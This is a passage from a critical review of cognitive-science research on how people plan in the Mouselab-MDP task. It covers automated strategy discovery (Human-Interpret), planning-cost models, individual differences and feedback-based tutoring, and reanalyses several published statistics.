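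Some results are hard to accept at face value. For example, metareasoning accounts for more than 75% of the influence, on average, in the three strategies similar to breadth-first search. But two of these strategies consist of opening everything level by level, regardless of what each click reveals, which requires no reasoning about which click would be most useful.

The researchers tested whether the microscope could track these influences over time. They simulated people whose strategies relied increasingly or decreasingly on one of the five groups, and the microscope recovered the trends very accurately. But the percentages are fixed for each strategy, so two people with the same label get the same percentages. The test is therefore further evidence that the microscope can recover listed strategies, though it can't show that the weights correspond to distinct mental systems.

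Jain and colleagues decided against tracking changes in a person's weights directly, partly because the answer would depend on their "somewhat arbitrary choice of features". The percentages depend on the same choice, which is a reason for caution. A shift in them over an experiment is good evidence that people's clicks changed, but showing that one mental system took over from another would need evidence from outside the model, such as whether a second task that occupies people's attention reduces only the supposed metareasoning.

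## Discovering strategies without a hand-made list

Jain and colleagues needed about 120 days to work through people's search records and write their list of 79 strategies. Julian Skirzyński, Yash Raj Jain and Falk Lieder later automated much of this work in *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*. Their algorithm, *Human-Interpret*, takes search records from Mouselab-MDP and returns a short list of strategies, each written as instructions in English. It doesn't require a list of candidate strategies, but researchers do have to supply a vocabulary for describing them.

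### A vocabulary for clicks

The vocabulary consists of *predicates*, statements about a possible click that are true or false given what the person has seen so far. Examples are "this circle is an end" and "the last circle opened showed the highest possible reward". Grammar rules combine a few dozen simple predicates into more than 14,000, including comparisons such as "of all the unopened circles, this one is furthest from the start".

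Suppose someone on the standard six-path web opens three ends, sees −24, 24 and 48, and stops. Three predicates are enough to describe this search record.

| What the person does | Is the circle an end? | Is it already open? | Has a 48 appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens an end, sees −24 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens an end, sees 24 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens an end, sees 48 | Yes | No | No |
| Stops | – | – | Yes |

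The pattern is obvious here because the table shows only the three predicates that matter. The algorithm has to find those three among thousands, using data that mix many people's strategies.

### From search records to instructions

Human-Interpret first sorts the search records into clusters. Each cluster has a softmax click model like those in the computational microscope, but with 19 features and no preset weights. *Expectation maximization*, a standard method, alternates between estimating which cluster each record belongs to and adjusting the clusters' weights to fit their records. The algorithm then simplifies each cluster's model by keeping only the most probable action in each situation (or several, if they tie), and simulates clicks from the simplified model.

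The next step is to find a logical formula that imitates the simulated clicks. For this, Human-Interpret uses a modified version of *AI-Interpret*, an algorithm from *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* that was built to explain optimal strategies calculated by a computer. It looks for a short formula that is true of the simulated clicks and false of the clicks that the cluster's strategy would avoid. For the strategy in the example, the researchers illustrate the result as

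`not(is_observed) and is_leaf and not(is_max_observed)`

A "leaf" is an end, so the formula allows a click on any unopened end until a 48 appears. The person stops when the formula allows no more clicks.

When no short formula fits all the simulated clicks, AI-Interpret drops the group that is hardest to describe and tries again with the rest. The original version also required a formula to earn at least 70% as much as the strategy it described. This threshold doesn't work for people's strategies, which can be poor. If a person's strategy earns 1 point and the optimal one earns 100, a formula that earns 50 would pass despite describing a very different strategy. Human-Interpret instead limits the gap between the formula's reward and the cluster's reward, measured as a share of the optimal reward. In this example, the gap is (50 − 1)/100 = 0.49.

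The formula is a test to apply before each click, which makes it an awkward way to explain a plan. Human-Interpret therefore rewrites it as a procedure, using terms such as "next" and "until" from *linear temporal logic*, a logic for statements about sequences. In the appendix to *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, the procedure for this strategy starts with `among(not(is_observed) and is_leaf)`, followed by an "until" clause that is met when every end is open or the last click revealed a 48 at an end.

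Finally, a dictionary replaces each predicate with a phrase. The procedure becomes "Click on the nodes satisfying all of the following conditions: they are unobserved leaves", plus an instruction to repeat this until one of the two finishing conditions is met.

### Choosing the number of strategies

The researchers repeat this procedure with 1 to 20 clusters and discard any result in which a cluster has no description. They compare the remaining results using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. To measure fit, they assume that each record comes from one of K descriptions, all equally likely. They also assume that, at each step, the person takes an action consistent with the description with probability 1 − ε and an inconsistent one with probability ε.

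If ε is 0.1, the record in the example has a probability under its description of

(0.9 × 1/6) × (0.9 × 1/5) × (0.9 × 1/4) × 0.9 ≈ 0.0055

because the person has six ends to choose from, then five, then four, and then should stop. Random clicking would produce the same record with a probability of 1/13 × 1/12 × 1/11 × 1/10, which is about 94 times lower.

The output varies from run to run, so the researchers run the whole algorithm ten times and keep only the strategies that appear in at least seven runs.

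### What the algorithm found

The researchers tested Human-Interpret on data from the experiment behind the list of 79. A typical set of ten runs produced five strategies.

| Strategy | Share according to Human-Interpret | Share according to the hand-made list | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ends until one shows 48, in pairs from the same arm | 31% | 0.36% | 0.77 |
| Open nothing | 22.6% | 13.2% | 0.26 |
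| Open ends until one shows 48, in any order | 16.7% | 36.6% | 0.75 |
| Open all the ends, in pairs from the same arm | 6.3% | Not listed | 0.36 |
| Click at random | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.00 |

The last column compares how probable people's actions were under the description with how probable they would have been if everyone had followed it perfectly. A description of random clicking always scores 1 because it allows any action.

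Four of the five strategies are on the hand-made list, where they account for 51.3% of the data. Almost all of that comes from two strategies: opening ends in any order until one shows 48, and opening nothing. The first may also have been unusually easy to find, because it is close to optimal on this web and one of the experiment's three groups received feedback after every click to teach them the optimal strategy.

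Overall, the five descriptions predicted people's clicks about three times as well as random clicking, compared with almost four times for the hand-made list. The automated analysis took 20 days. Studying the task and building the vocabulary took about two weeks, computing took five days and checking the output took one day.

The two methods disagree most about the strategy in the top row. The researchers argue that the hand-made analysis mislabelled most of its uses as the more general strategy of opening ends in any order. This is plausible because someone who picks ends at random has a one in five chance of opening the other end of the same arm second, so a single record that starts this way is five times as probable under the more specific strategy. The researchers also found that people's clicks fitted the specific strategy considerably better than the strategies the microscope had assigned.

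### How much the accuracy scores mean

To measure reliability, the researchers ran the algorithm 21 times. The runs produced 21 distinct strategies in total, 10 of which matched the hand-made list. The researchers treated these 10 as correct and the other 11 as noise, then checked how well the rule, which keeps strategies found in at least seven of ten runs, separated the two groups.

| Measure | Calculation for the typical result | Score |
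|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the output that is correct | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Recall: share of the correct strategies in the output | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Accuracy: share of all 21 strategies sorted correctly | (4 + 10) of 21 | 67% |

The 40% recall counts only strategies that the algorithm found at least once. Recall across all 79 strategies on the list would be about 5%. The accuracy score is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that rejected everything would get 11 of 21 right, or 52%.

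The researchers report a roughly 80% chance that repeating the analysis gives the same strategies, but this is probably too high. They estimated it by drawing many sets of ten runs from the same 21, so two sets share nearly five runs on average. They also chose the threshold of seven using some of these sets and tested it on others, so the test data were not really new.

A deeper problem is that the test counts any strategy missing from the hand-made list as a mistake. It can show that the algorithm rediscovers strategies people have already found, but not whether it can discover new ones, which is the algorithm's main purpose. A better test would check whether a strategy found only by Human-Interpret predicts the clicks of new participants.

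### What it missed

The algorithm did not find one of the three most common strategies on the hand-made list. People who use this strategy open the ends in random order and stop after seeing the second-highest reward, 24, twice in a row. It accounted for about 6% of trials. The algorithm couldn't describe it because the vocabulary had no predicate for the second-highest reward.

A missing predicate can also distort the strategies that the algorithm does find. "Open all the ends, in pairs" is nearly the same as a listed strategy but has no rule for stopping early. The researchers think this happened because AI-Interpret dropped clicks that it couldn't describe. It used only 67% of the simulated clicks to build its descriptions, yet each description is treated as covering its whole cluster.

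The description "Open nothing" matches the simplified cluster perfectly but fits people's actual behaviour poorly, with a score of only 0.26. The researchers attribute this to clusters that mix very different clicks. Simplifying such a cluster can worsen the fit. Suppose its click model gives stopping a probability of 0.28 and each of the 12 circles 0.06. People in this cluster click 72% of the time, but the simplified version never clicks because stopping is the single most probable action.

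The number of clusters limits the results too. With at most 20 clusters, the algorithm can't find anywhere near 79 strategies and has to merge similar ones. The researchers estimate that allowing 80 clusters would take about four times as long. Missing predicates are a separate problem from merged strategies, so solving both would require a larger vocabulary as well as more clusters.

The method therefore still depends on human judgement, but for choosing the vocabulary rather than listing the strategies. The researchers suggest improving the vocabulary in rounds. After each run, the algorithm would pick out the trials that its descriptions predict hardly better than chance, and a person would examine them and add the missing predicates.

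A different task may need new predicates and a new way to record planning. For chess, the researchers propose giving players a second board where they can try moves before playing them on the real one. The predicates could then describe how often a player has tried a move and how many steps ahead they have looked.

### Whether people can follow the descriptions

The researchers say their automatic descriptions are about as understandable as human ones, but they base this on their own reading of the descriptions. The best evidence that people can use such descriptions comes from the earlier work on AI-Interpret, which turned optimal strategies into flowcharts. In three experiments, all using the same six-path layout of the web, some people had a flowchart while they planned and others didn't.

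| | Largest stakes at the ends | Largest stakes at the start | Equal stakes everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 157 | 146 | 119 |
| Clicks matching the flowchart, without it | 46.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Clicks matching the flowchart, with it | 74.1% | 65.7% | 54.0% |
| Score without the flowchart | 33.25 | 22.85 | 4.00 |
| Score with the flowchart | 36.80 | 24.45 | 6.20 |
| Score of the flowchart's own strategy | 39.17 | 28.47 | 7.03 |
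| Score of the optimal strategy | 39.97 | 30.14 | 9.33 |

The figures for people are medians. Scores improved clearly in the first and third experiments, but the difference in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

People could evidently use the flowcharts, although comparing them with people who had no flowchart probably exaggerates how much they understood. Those with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. The researchers had also translated the flowcharts by hand and refined the wording after pilot tests, whereas Human-Interpret's sentences come straight from a dictionary and are much clumsier.

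### Small neural networks trained on choices

Human-Interpret can describe only what its vocabulary covers. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) avoid this limit by using no vocabulary. A *recurrent neural network* carries one number per unit from each trial to the next. The network takes in the last action, where it led and the reward that followed, updates these numbers, and predicts the next choice. The researchers fitted a separate network to each person or animal.

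They used only choices, with no search records, and the tasks mostly involved learning from rewards. In one, a monkey chose repeatedly between two options, and the better option changed without warning. Across six tasks, the networks predicted choices better than traditional models that tracked the same number of changing quantities. One to four units were usually enough for animals' choices, while people's choices in more complex tasks needed 5 to 20.

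With so few units, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the network's preferences. In a two-unit network fitted to one monkey, when an option gave no reward, its value drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as standard models of forgetting assume. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a standard learning model, it performed better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the network. Human-Interpret's evaluation has no comparable check on a newly discovered strategy.

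The networks produce no instructions, so a researcher has to work out what the plots mean. When a network has more than two units, the plots no longer show everything, and Ji-An and colleagues summarise the network with a linear approximation that can hide details. But the networks cover more of the data than Human-Interpret because they have to predict every choice, including those that are hard to describe.

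They also need a lot of data. Individual networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials before they beat traditional models. In one task with mice, 350 trials were enough when a large network was first trained on all the animals and a small one then learned to imitate its predictions for a single mouse. Participants in the Mouselab-MDP experiment completed only 30 trials each.

For research on planning, the bigger limitation is that these networks rely on choices. They describe how preferences change from one trial to the next, but not what someone considers before a single decision. In principle, researchers could train a network to predict clicks instead, since each click is also a choice among visible options.

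### Programs written by language models

A language model can also propose strategies as short computer programs. Researchers score each program on how well it predicts people's behaviour, then ask the model to improve the best ones. They can use choices alone if the program has to predict the final choice, or search records if it has to predict the next click.

A program can be as readable as Human-Interpret's procedures and doesn't need a fixed list of predicates, so it could easily include a rule about the second-highest reward. But the search covers only the ideas that the language model proposes, and these may favour strategies already described in the literature. Programs can also become long and hard to read as the model adds special cases to improve the fit, unless the score penalises length.

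## How strategies differ between people and environments

On the standard six-path web, where the ends are worth ±24 or ±48, Jain and colleagues found that one of their 79 strategies was clearly the most common. People using it opened ends in random order until one showed 48, which is close to the optimal strategy. It accounted for 36.6% of trials, and 55.1% of people used it at least once.

| Type of strategy | Share of all trials | People who ever used it | How often those people used it |
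|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing goal-setting, limited backward planning | 50.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Frugal planning | 14.8% | 34.1% | 41.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 11.3% | 43.8% | 24.6% |
| Local search | 7.4% | 27.3% | 25.8% |
| Myopic planning | 6.5% | 29.0% | 21.2% |
| Frugal goal-setting | 6.1% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

Most of the frugal planning consisted of opening nothing. About a quarter of people did this at some point, and they did it on almost half their trials. Myopic planning and local search were each used by more than a quarter of people, but on only a fifth to a quarter of those people's trials. The percentages of people who used each type add up to 232%, so the average person used more than two of the six types.

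These figures seem to combine practice trials with later ones, and people who received feedback with people who didn't. Some of the feedback taught people to search the ends, so the near-optimal strategy would probably be less common without it. The percentages of people also fit the sample of 176 in the 2019 version of the method, not the 164 people in the 2022 experiment.

Felso applied the same classification to 122 other people, who each solved 40 problems on this web. Over the last 20 problems, 74 of them (61%) used the near-optimal strategy more than any other. No more than seven people favoured any one of the other strategies. About half the people used only one strategy for all 20 problems.

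### Moving the large rewards

Two other webs have the same six-path layout but different rewards. In the *decreasing-variance* web, rewards are ±24 or ±48 at the first step, ±4 or ±8 at the second, and ±2 or ±4 at the ends. In the *constant-variance* web, every circle is worth ±5 or ±10. Another web has five steps, and its rewards vary most at the ends, where their standard deviation is 32, compared with 1 at the first step.

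The next table covers only test trials, which came after practice, so its figures cannot be compared with those above. A dash means less than 3%.

| Type of strategy | Largest stakes at the ends | Same, five steps | Largest stakes at the start | Equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing goal-setting, limited backward planning | 62.9% | 38.9% | – | 6.8% |
| Myopic planning | 4.7% | 3.2% | 53.4% | 46.8% |
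| Similar to best-first search | – | – | 33.0% | 26.8% |
| Frugal planning | 11.0% | 16.2% | 12.6% | 2.1% |
| Frugal goal-setting | 3.8% | 6.8% | – | 7.5% |
| Local search | 5.5% | 4.1% | – | 3.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 10.2% | 24.6% | – | 4.6% |

When the large rewards are at the start, goal-setting almost disappears and most people begin with the first step. Myopic planning accounted for 53.4% of trials. Most of these (43.5% of all trials) involved strategies that open first-step circles and ends until one shows a gain, while opening all the first-step circles made up 5.3%. The difference between these strategies may hardly matter on this web, because someone who starts with the first-step circles will find a gain there in 1 − 0.5³ = 88% of problems, and so will rarely open the ends.

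The data for these webs came from separate experiments, some with 10 practice problems and others with 30. People in the five-step experiment had also practised on the three-step version. Differences in practice and feedback could therefore explain part of the contrast, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Within a single experiment, Callaway and colleagues compared webs with large stakes at the ends to webs with large stakes at the start, and found an even sharper contrast in people's first clicks. Both groups in that experiment earned about 80% of what the optimal strategy would have earned.

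### Common strategies that score badly

To see whether people favoured the strategies that earned the most, Jain and colleagues estimated each strategy's earnings with 100,000 simulations. They rescaled the results for each web so that the worst of the 79 strategies scored 0 and the best scored 1.

| Web | Most common strategy | Best strategy used on at least 3% of trials | Opening nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
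| Largest stakes at the ends | Open ends until one shows 48: 45.1% of trials, score 1.00 | The same | 10.6%, score 0.13 |
| Same, five steps | Search the ends for the best possible reward: 20.8%, score 1.00 | The same | 16.2%, score 0.28 |
| Largest stakes at the start | Open first-step circles and ends until one shows a gain: 32.7%, score 0.97 | Open all first-step circles: 5.3%, score 1.00 | 12.5%, score 0.00 |
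| Equal stakes | Open first-step circles until one is good enough: 17.9%, score 0.81 | Open first-step circles and ends until one shows a gain: 5.5%, score 1.00 | Under 3% |

In the web with the largest stakes at the start, the best of the three first-step circles is worth 31.5 points on average. Opening all three takes 3 points, which leaves 28.5, while opening nothing earns 0 on average. A score of 0.97 therefore corresponds to about 27.6 points, and people who used the most common strategy gave up less than a point per problem.

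Opening nothing lowers the score much more, and it remained common on three of the four webs even after practice. It was rarest on the equal-stakes web, where planning helps least. The optimal strategy earns about 9 points there, compared with about 30 when the largest stakes are at the start and 40 when they are at the ends. If people skipped planning because they judged that it would gain them little, they should have skipped it most on the equal-stakes web. Some people on that web opened too much instead. One such strategy, best-first search with no rule for stopping early, accounted for 6.4% of trials and scored 0.74.

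Individuals also varied in how much they gained from planning. In an earlier experiment on the equal-stakes web, Callaway and colleagues calculated the share of the available value that each person's clicks captured. The average was 80.0%, with a range of 0% to 98.5%. Most people did well, and the researchers suggest the rest may form a separate group.

### Describing people by what planning costs them

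A strategy label describes someone's clicks without explaining why they chose them. The planning costs that Felso estimates are meant to supply that explanation. Each person has five weights, and the subjective cost of a click is

cost = w_effort + w_depth·d + w_distance·L + w_forward·F + w_backward·B

- **d** is how many steps the circle is from the start.
- **L** is its distance on the screen from the previous click, to allow for the effort of moving the mouse.
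- **F** is 1 if the circle before it on the route is still closed, and 0 otherwise. A person with a high w_forward prefers to search forwards.
- **B** is 1 if the circle is not an end and every circle directly after it is still closed, and 0 otherwise. A person with a high w_backward prefers to work back from the ends.

The model subtracts this cost from the click's value in the one-click model, then applies the softmax rule, with noise as a sixth parameter.

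The table shows the value of a first click on the standard six-path web after subtracting a depth cost, with the other four weights at zero. Also subtracting the 1-point fee would lower every value by 1 without changing the best action.

| w_depth | First-step circle | Second-step circle | End | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 18 | Open an end |
| 5 | −3.5 | −7 | 3 | Open an end |
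| 7.5 | −6 | −12 | −4.5 | Open nothing |
| 10 | −8.5 | −17 | −12 | Open nothing |

As the depth cost rises on this web, the best action goes straight from opening an end circle to opening nothing, because first-step circles are worth so little. A high depth cost therefore doesn't make it best to plan short-sightedly by opening only the nearest circles. Adding the other costs doesn't change this for weights from 0 to 10, the range Felso tried. If a person always starts with a first-step circle, the model can explain this only by assuming that their clicks are partly random.

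### Does everyone need all five costs?

Felso fitted models with every combination of the five costs to the last 20 trials from each of the 122 people. With everyone's data pooled, the model with all five costs was clearly the best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It was also the best in data from 116 other people, on the webs with equal stakes and the webs with the largest stakes at the start.

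The full model had the best overall fit, but it was the best description of practically nobody in an analysis that allowed different people to have different models. A model with only the distance cost best described an estimated 23 of the 122 people, and one with only the effort cost best described about 20. As in the comparison of 48 heuristics, the model with the best overall fit need not be the best description of any one person. Felso used the full model for everyone, which gives each person a score on the same five scales, but a weight above zero is weak evidence that the person has that cost.

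The fitted model reproduced some of the differences between people. Its predictions of how many times each person would click correlated with their actual clicks at 0.76 for first-step circles and 0.59 for ends. The model's weights were fitted to these same trials, so the correlations would probably be lower on new trials.

### Recovering costs that are already known

To test the method, Felso simulated people with known weights and tried to recover those weights from 20 trials per person. The correlation between true and estimated weights was 0.88 for distance, 0.77 for depth, 0.71 for the backward weight, 0.69 for the forward weight and 0.54 for effort. The estimates of the backward weight were very uncertain, with a typical 95% interval covering 8 points of the 10-point range.

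Real people's costs are unknown, so another experiment added known costs by making people wait after each click. The wait in seconds was the added depth cost times the circle's number of steps from the start, plus the added effort cost. With a depth cost of 5 and an effort cost of 2, a person waited 7 seconds after opening a first-step circle and 17 seconds after opening an end circle, three steps from the start. The 335 people in the analysis also completed 15 problems without waits, to show how they normally planned.

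With the waits, people made 1.7 clicks per problem instead of 3.6, and the share of clicks on ends fell from 75% to 57%. But the method poorly inferred which costs each person had received. Its predictions of the added depth cost, which was 0, 2, 5 or 10, had a typical error of 3.97. Guessing the average for everyone would have given an error of about 3.8 if the four values were equally common.

The method did better when it only had to decide whether someone's added depth cost was high or low. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The claim that the method works for around 70% of people comes from this result. For the effort cost, the method was right 51% of the time.

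### Planning costs and questionnaires

If the weights reflect how people plan in daily life, they should be related to what people say about themselves. Felso gave 710 people the web task, the Cognitive Reflection Test (a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers), and questionnaires on subjects such as planning, impulsivity, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms.

The preregistered analysis tested whether adding the weights and the noise parameter to age, gender and an intelligence test improved predictions. It did not significantly improve predictions of any of the 15 outcomes, including the three measures of planning and thinking about the future. The study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect that explained roughly 5% of the differences between people, so a strong relationship is unlikely, though a weak one remains possible.

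Strategy labels did no better than the weights. Counting clicks at each step worked slightly better. People who opened more end circles and fewer second-step circles scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test. This link may reflect general problem-solving ability more than a tendency to plan.

In a further search for correlations, only two remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. People with a higher distance cost scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test (−0.15) and on the intelligence test (−0.13). The distance cost may partly capture a reluctance to look ahead, because the circles furthest away on the screen are also the furthest into the future. The effort of moving a mouse seems unlikely to explain the correlations. Felso suggests using a different layout to separate distance on the screen from distance into the future.

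### Age

Older people seem to use forward search more often. Felso reports that Das and colleagues found in 2019 that younger adults were more likely to use the optimal strategy on Mouselab-MDP, while older adults were more likely to use depth-first search. In the sample of 710, people who used forward search strategies had an average age of 36, compared with 32 for everyone else. Depth costs also rose slightly with age (correlation of 0.11).

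This correlation depended largely on a small group of 41 people who searched only forwards. After Felso removed them, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Some of these people may have wrongly believed they had to click in the order the spider walks. Older people also did slightly worse on questions about the rewards in the web, so part of the age difference may come from how well people understood the task.

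Age differences in planning also depend on the task. Felso cites research in which performance declined with age on the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between rods, but not on a task about scheduling a day's errands. Older adults may make up for some of the decline by drawing on experience, which is of little use on an abstract web.

### Are the differences stable?

No test-retest evidence shows that these planning costs are stable traits. Felso says so and leaves open whether someone's weights would be the same half an hour later, let alone a year later. Many people keep to one strategy for 20 problems, but this shows only that they are consistent within a session.

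A retest would also need better measurements. In the simulations, estimated effort costs correlated at 0.54 with the true ones. If two sessions had independent errors of that size, their estimates would correlate at only about 0.54² = 0.29, even if nobody's true cost had changed. The same calculation gives about 0.59 for the depth cost and 0.77 for the distance cost. Longer sessions should raise these limits, though people might keep learning during them.

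The weights seem to depend on the environment. The average backward weight was 4.3 on the web with the largest stakes at the ends, 2.1 with equal stakes, and 1.2 with the largest stakes at the start. Different people took part each time, but if the weight measured only a fixed personal cost, its average should be similar in each group. It seems to partly reflect the strategy that suits each web. A more informative retest would give the same people two different webs on different days and check whether those with the highest costs on one also have the highest costs on the other.

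## How strategies change with practice and feedback

People change how they plan within a single session, even without feedback. In the experiment behind the list of 79 strategies, Jain and colleagues found that people who received no feedback started mostly with frugal planning (opening little or nothing) and myopic planning. As they practised, searching the ends for a high reward became the most common type. Local search and frugal goal-setting became more common for a while and then declined, so they were probably intermediate steps for some people.

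### Feedback on planning and feedback on moves

All 164 people in this experiment solved 10 practice problems and 20 test problems on the standard six-path web. During practice, one group received feedback on how useful each click was and what the optimal strategy would have done. A second group received feedback only on their moves, and a third received none.

| | Feedback on planning | No feedback | Feedback on moves |
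|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| Near-optimal strategy | 58% | 31% | 24% |
| Forward planning | 2% | 14% or 16% | 15% |
| Points per test problem | 34.86 | 27.58 | 27.57 |

The paper gives two figures for forward planning without feedback, 14% in the comparison with feedback on planning and 16% in the comparison with feedback on moves. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to change either conclusion.

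Feedback on moves seems to have made people plan slightly worse, but the evidence is weak. Jain and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the drop from 31% to 24%. The size of their test statistic suggests that they treated 30 trials from each person as independent, although many people use the same strategy for long stretches. If people's individual rates had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, this 7-point difference would have a standard error of about 8 points. The 27-point benefit of feedback on planning would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

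This experiment was a pilot for a larger project by Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*. They built a computer tutor that makes people wait after a poor click. The delay in seconds is

delay = 2 + a × (value of the best planning operation − value of the one chosen)

An optimal click causes no delay. The researchers set the parameter *a* so that moving without any planning caused a 42-second delay. Skipping planning loses about 40 points on this web, so the delay after a suboptimal choice is roughly two seconds plus one second per point lost.

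Feedback on moves used the same formula, but compared the chosen direction with the best direction given all the rewards, including those the person had not uncovered. It could therefore punish good planning. Suppose someone opens an end circle on the left arm, sees 48 and stops, as someone following the optimal strategy would. If the circles on the way contain −4 and −8, the route earns 36. If a route on the right would have earned 60, the person has to wait about 26 seconds and learns that they should have gone right.

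### Different paths to the same strategy

Jain and colleagues also traced the series of strategies that each person used. Of these learning paths, 86% were unique, but some common paths appear when the strategies are grouped into types. In the next table, "goal-setting" is short for maximizing goal-setting with limited backward planning, the type that includes the near-optimal strategy.

| Feedback on planning | No feedback | Feedback on moves |
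|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting throughout: 22% | Frugal planning throughout: 7% | Frugal planning throughout: 11% |
| Miscellaneous, then goal-setting: 16% | Myopic, local search, then goal-setting: 6% | Myopic throughout: 4% |
| Frugal goal-setting, then goal-setting: 7% | Goal-setting throughout: 6% | Frugal, myopic, frugal, then myopic: 4% |

People who received feedback on their planning also went through fewer types of strategy than people in the other two groups. The percentages for specific paths are rough, since 4% of a group is only two people.

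The figure of 86% probably exaggerates how differently people learn. The microscope mislabelled about seven of every 30 trials for simulated people who learned from their results, so it could easily infer different paths for two people who went through the same sequence of strategies.

### Does the strategy transfer?

In another experiment, people practised on the three-step web, with or without feedback on their planning, and then moved to the five-step web. According to the microscope, both groups carried the near-optimal strategy over. But this analysis doesn't include people who started on the five-step web, so some participants may instead have worked out on the longer web that they should look at the ends.

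The tutor study is a better test because it compares how people with different training do on the same new task. Callaway and colleagues scored people on a scale where 0 is the average score for picking a route at random and 100 is the score of an optimal or near-optimal strategy. The last column shows how much better people did with feedback on their planning than with no feedback, in standard deviations.

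| Test task | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same three-step web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Five-step flight planning, immediately | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Equal-stakes web, after practice on that web | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

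The first four rows come from experiments with between 151 and 297 people each. In the flight-planning task, people had to plan five steps instead of three and pay $3 per click instead of $1. If the new task alone had taught people to look at the ends first, all three groups should have done about equally well. The tutor's benefit also lasted at least a day. Similar shares of each group did not return for the second session.

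On the original web, people given feedback on their planning started with an end on 97.7% of test trials, compared with 66.1% for those without feedback. Starting with an end was worth an estimated 67 points, so the difference of 31.6 percentage points would add about 21 points, enough to explain the tutor's whole benefit. Scores were also strongly bimodal, so the tutor probably moved some people from a poor strategy to a good one rather than making everyone slightly better.

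Transfer to the road trip task, in which people planned a cheap trip to any city with an airport, was much weaker. Hotel prices varied far more in airport cities than elsewhere, so it made sense to check prices there first. People trained by the tutor did so on 46.3% of trials, compared with 39.4% for those who had practised without feedback. The tutor-trained group's total score was not significantly better than that of people who had received feedback on their moves. Both tasks were also part of one online session, which may have made the connection between them easier to see than it would be in everyday life.

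Another experiment suggests that people learned a procedure without learning when to use it. After training, they kept searching the ends first in a new environment where this wasn't especially effective.

Callaway and colleagues also tested the two parts of the feedback separately. People who received both the delays and the information about better clicks scored 87.5, compared with 77.7 for those who received only the delays, 71.8 for those who received only the information, and 75.8 for those who received no feedback. The researchers call the delays especially critical, but delays alone had no detectable benefit, so it is safer to conclude that the combination works.

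People can also follow a strategy without learning it first. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) gave people step-by-step instructions while they planned a road trip or chose a mortgage, and their decisions improved in both tasks. Giving instructions avoids the problem of transfer, but people need new ones for each kind of decision.

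### Learning how much to plan

People also have to learn when planning is worthwhile. The experiment in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* varied the size of the rewards and the fee per click. Each circle was worth −1,000, −100, −50, 50 or 100 points in the wide-range conditions and ±2, ±4 or ±6 points in the narrow-range conditions. The researchers recruited 52 people for each of the four conditions and gave each person 35 problems.

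| Rewards | Fee per click | Value of a first click before the fee | Average clicks | Change with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 5 | 160 | 5.58 | Increased |
| Wide range | 1 | 160 | 5.69 | Increased |
| Narrow range | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | Decreased |
| Narrow range | 1 | 2 | 2.59 | Decreased |

The third column applies the one-click calculation used earlier for the six-path web. In the narrow-range conditions, the first click reveals a loss half the time, and the person can avoid it by taking another route. The click is worth (0 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 6)/6 = 2 points. This is more than a fee of 1 but less than a fee of 5, and people clicked about four times as often when the fee was 1. In the wide-range conditions, one click is worth 160 points because it can help the person avoid losing 1,000. This is far more than either fee, and the number of clicks hardly differed between the two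 fees.

The researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked, reasoning that they had not planned. This makes sense when rewards vary widely, but when the range is narrow and the fee is 5, never clicking is almost certainly the best strategy. The exclusion may therefore have removed some of the people who adapted best, and the true average in that condition could be below 0.64.

Some people adapted in the wrong direction. With a narrow range and a low fee, people whose clicking increased seemed to overreact to recent results, with a fitted learning rate of 0.025 compared with 0.006 for those who adapted best. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04) and didn't appear in the other conditions. An earlier modelling study by He, Jain and Lieder (2021) suggested that people also fail to adapt because they don't learn at all or are reluctant to try alternatives.

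### Discovering a new strategy

In all these experiments, people might have been choosing among strategies they already knew. He and Lieder therefore designed a web that called for a strategy nobody was likely to have used before. People do best in this web by finding the only arm that starts with a gain and opening just one of its two ends, of which one is worth 50 and the other −50. That last click cost 30 points but raised the expected reward at the end from 0 to 50, a net gain of 20.

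To count as the new strategy, a search record had to show the person opening first-step circles only until they knew which arm had the gain, and then opening exactly one end of that arm. They could know this without seeing the gain, since losses on two arms meant it was on the third. None of the 79 known strategies meets both conditions.

The analysis included 349 of the 420 people recruited, and each solved 120 problems. The new strategy accounted for 0.79% of records on the first trial and 28.57% on the last. Since almost nobody started with it, the increase is good evidence that people acquired it during the experiment. The strategy was still hard to discover, since more than 70% of people weren't using it at the end.

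The increase might reflect learning about the web as much as learning how to plan. These people had to click to find out the fees, and their brief instructions gave the highest and lowest rewards but apparently not the pattern behind them. Someone who noticed that one arm always starts with a gain and leads to 50 and −50 could work out the best strategy by ordinary reasoning. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers could explain the pattern and the fees to some people at the start. If those people still needed dozens of trials to find the best strategy, not knowing the web couldn't be the main obstacle.

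### How metacognitive reinforcement learning works

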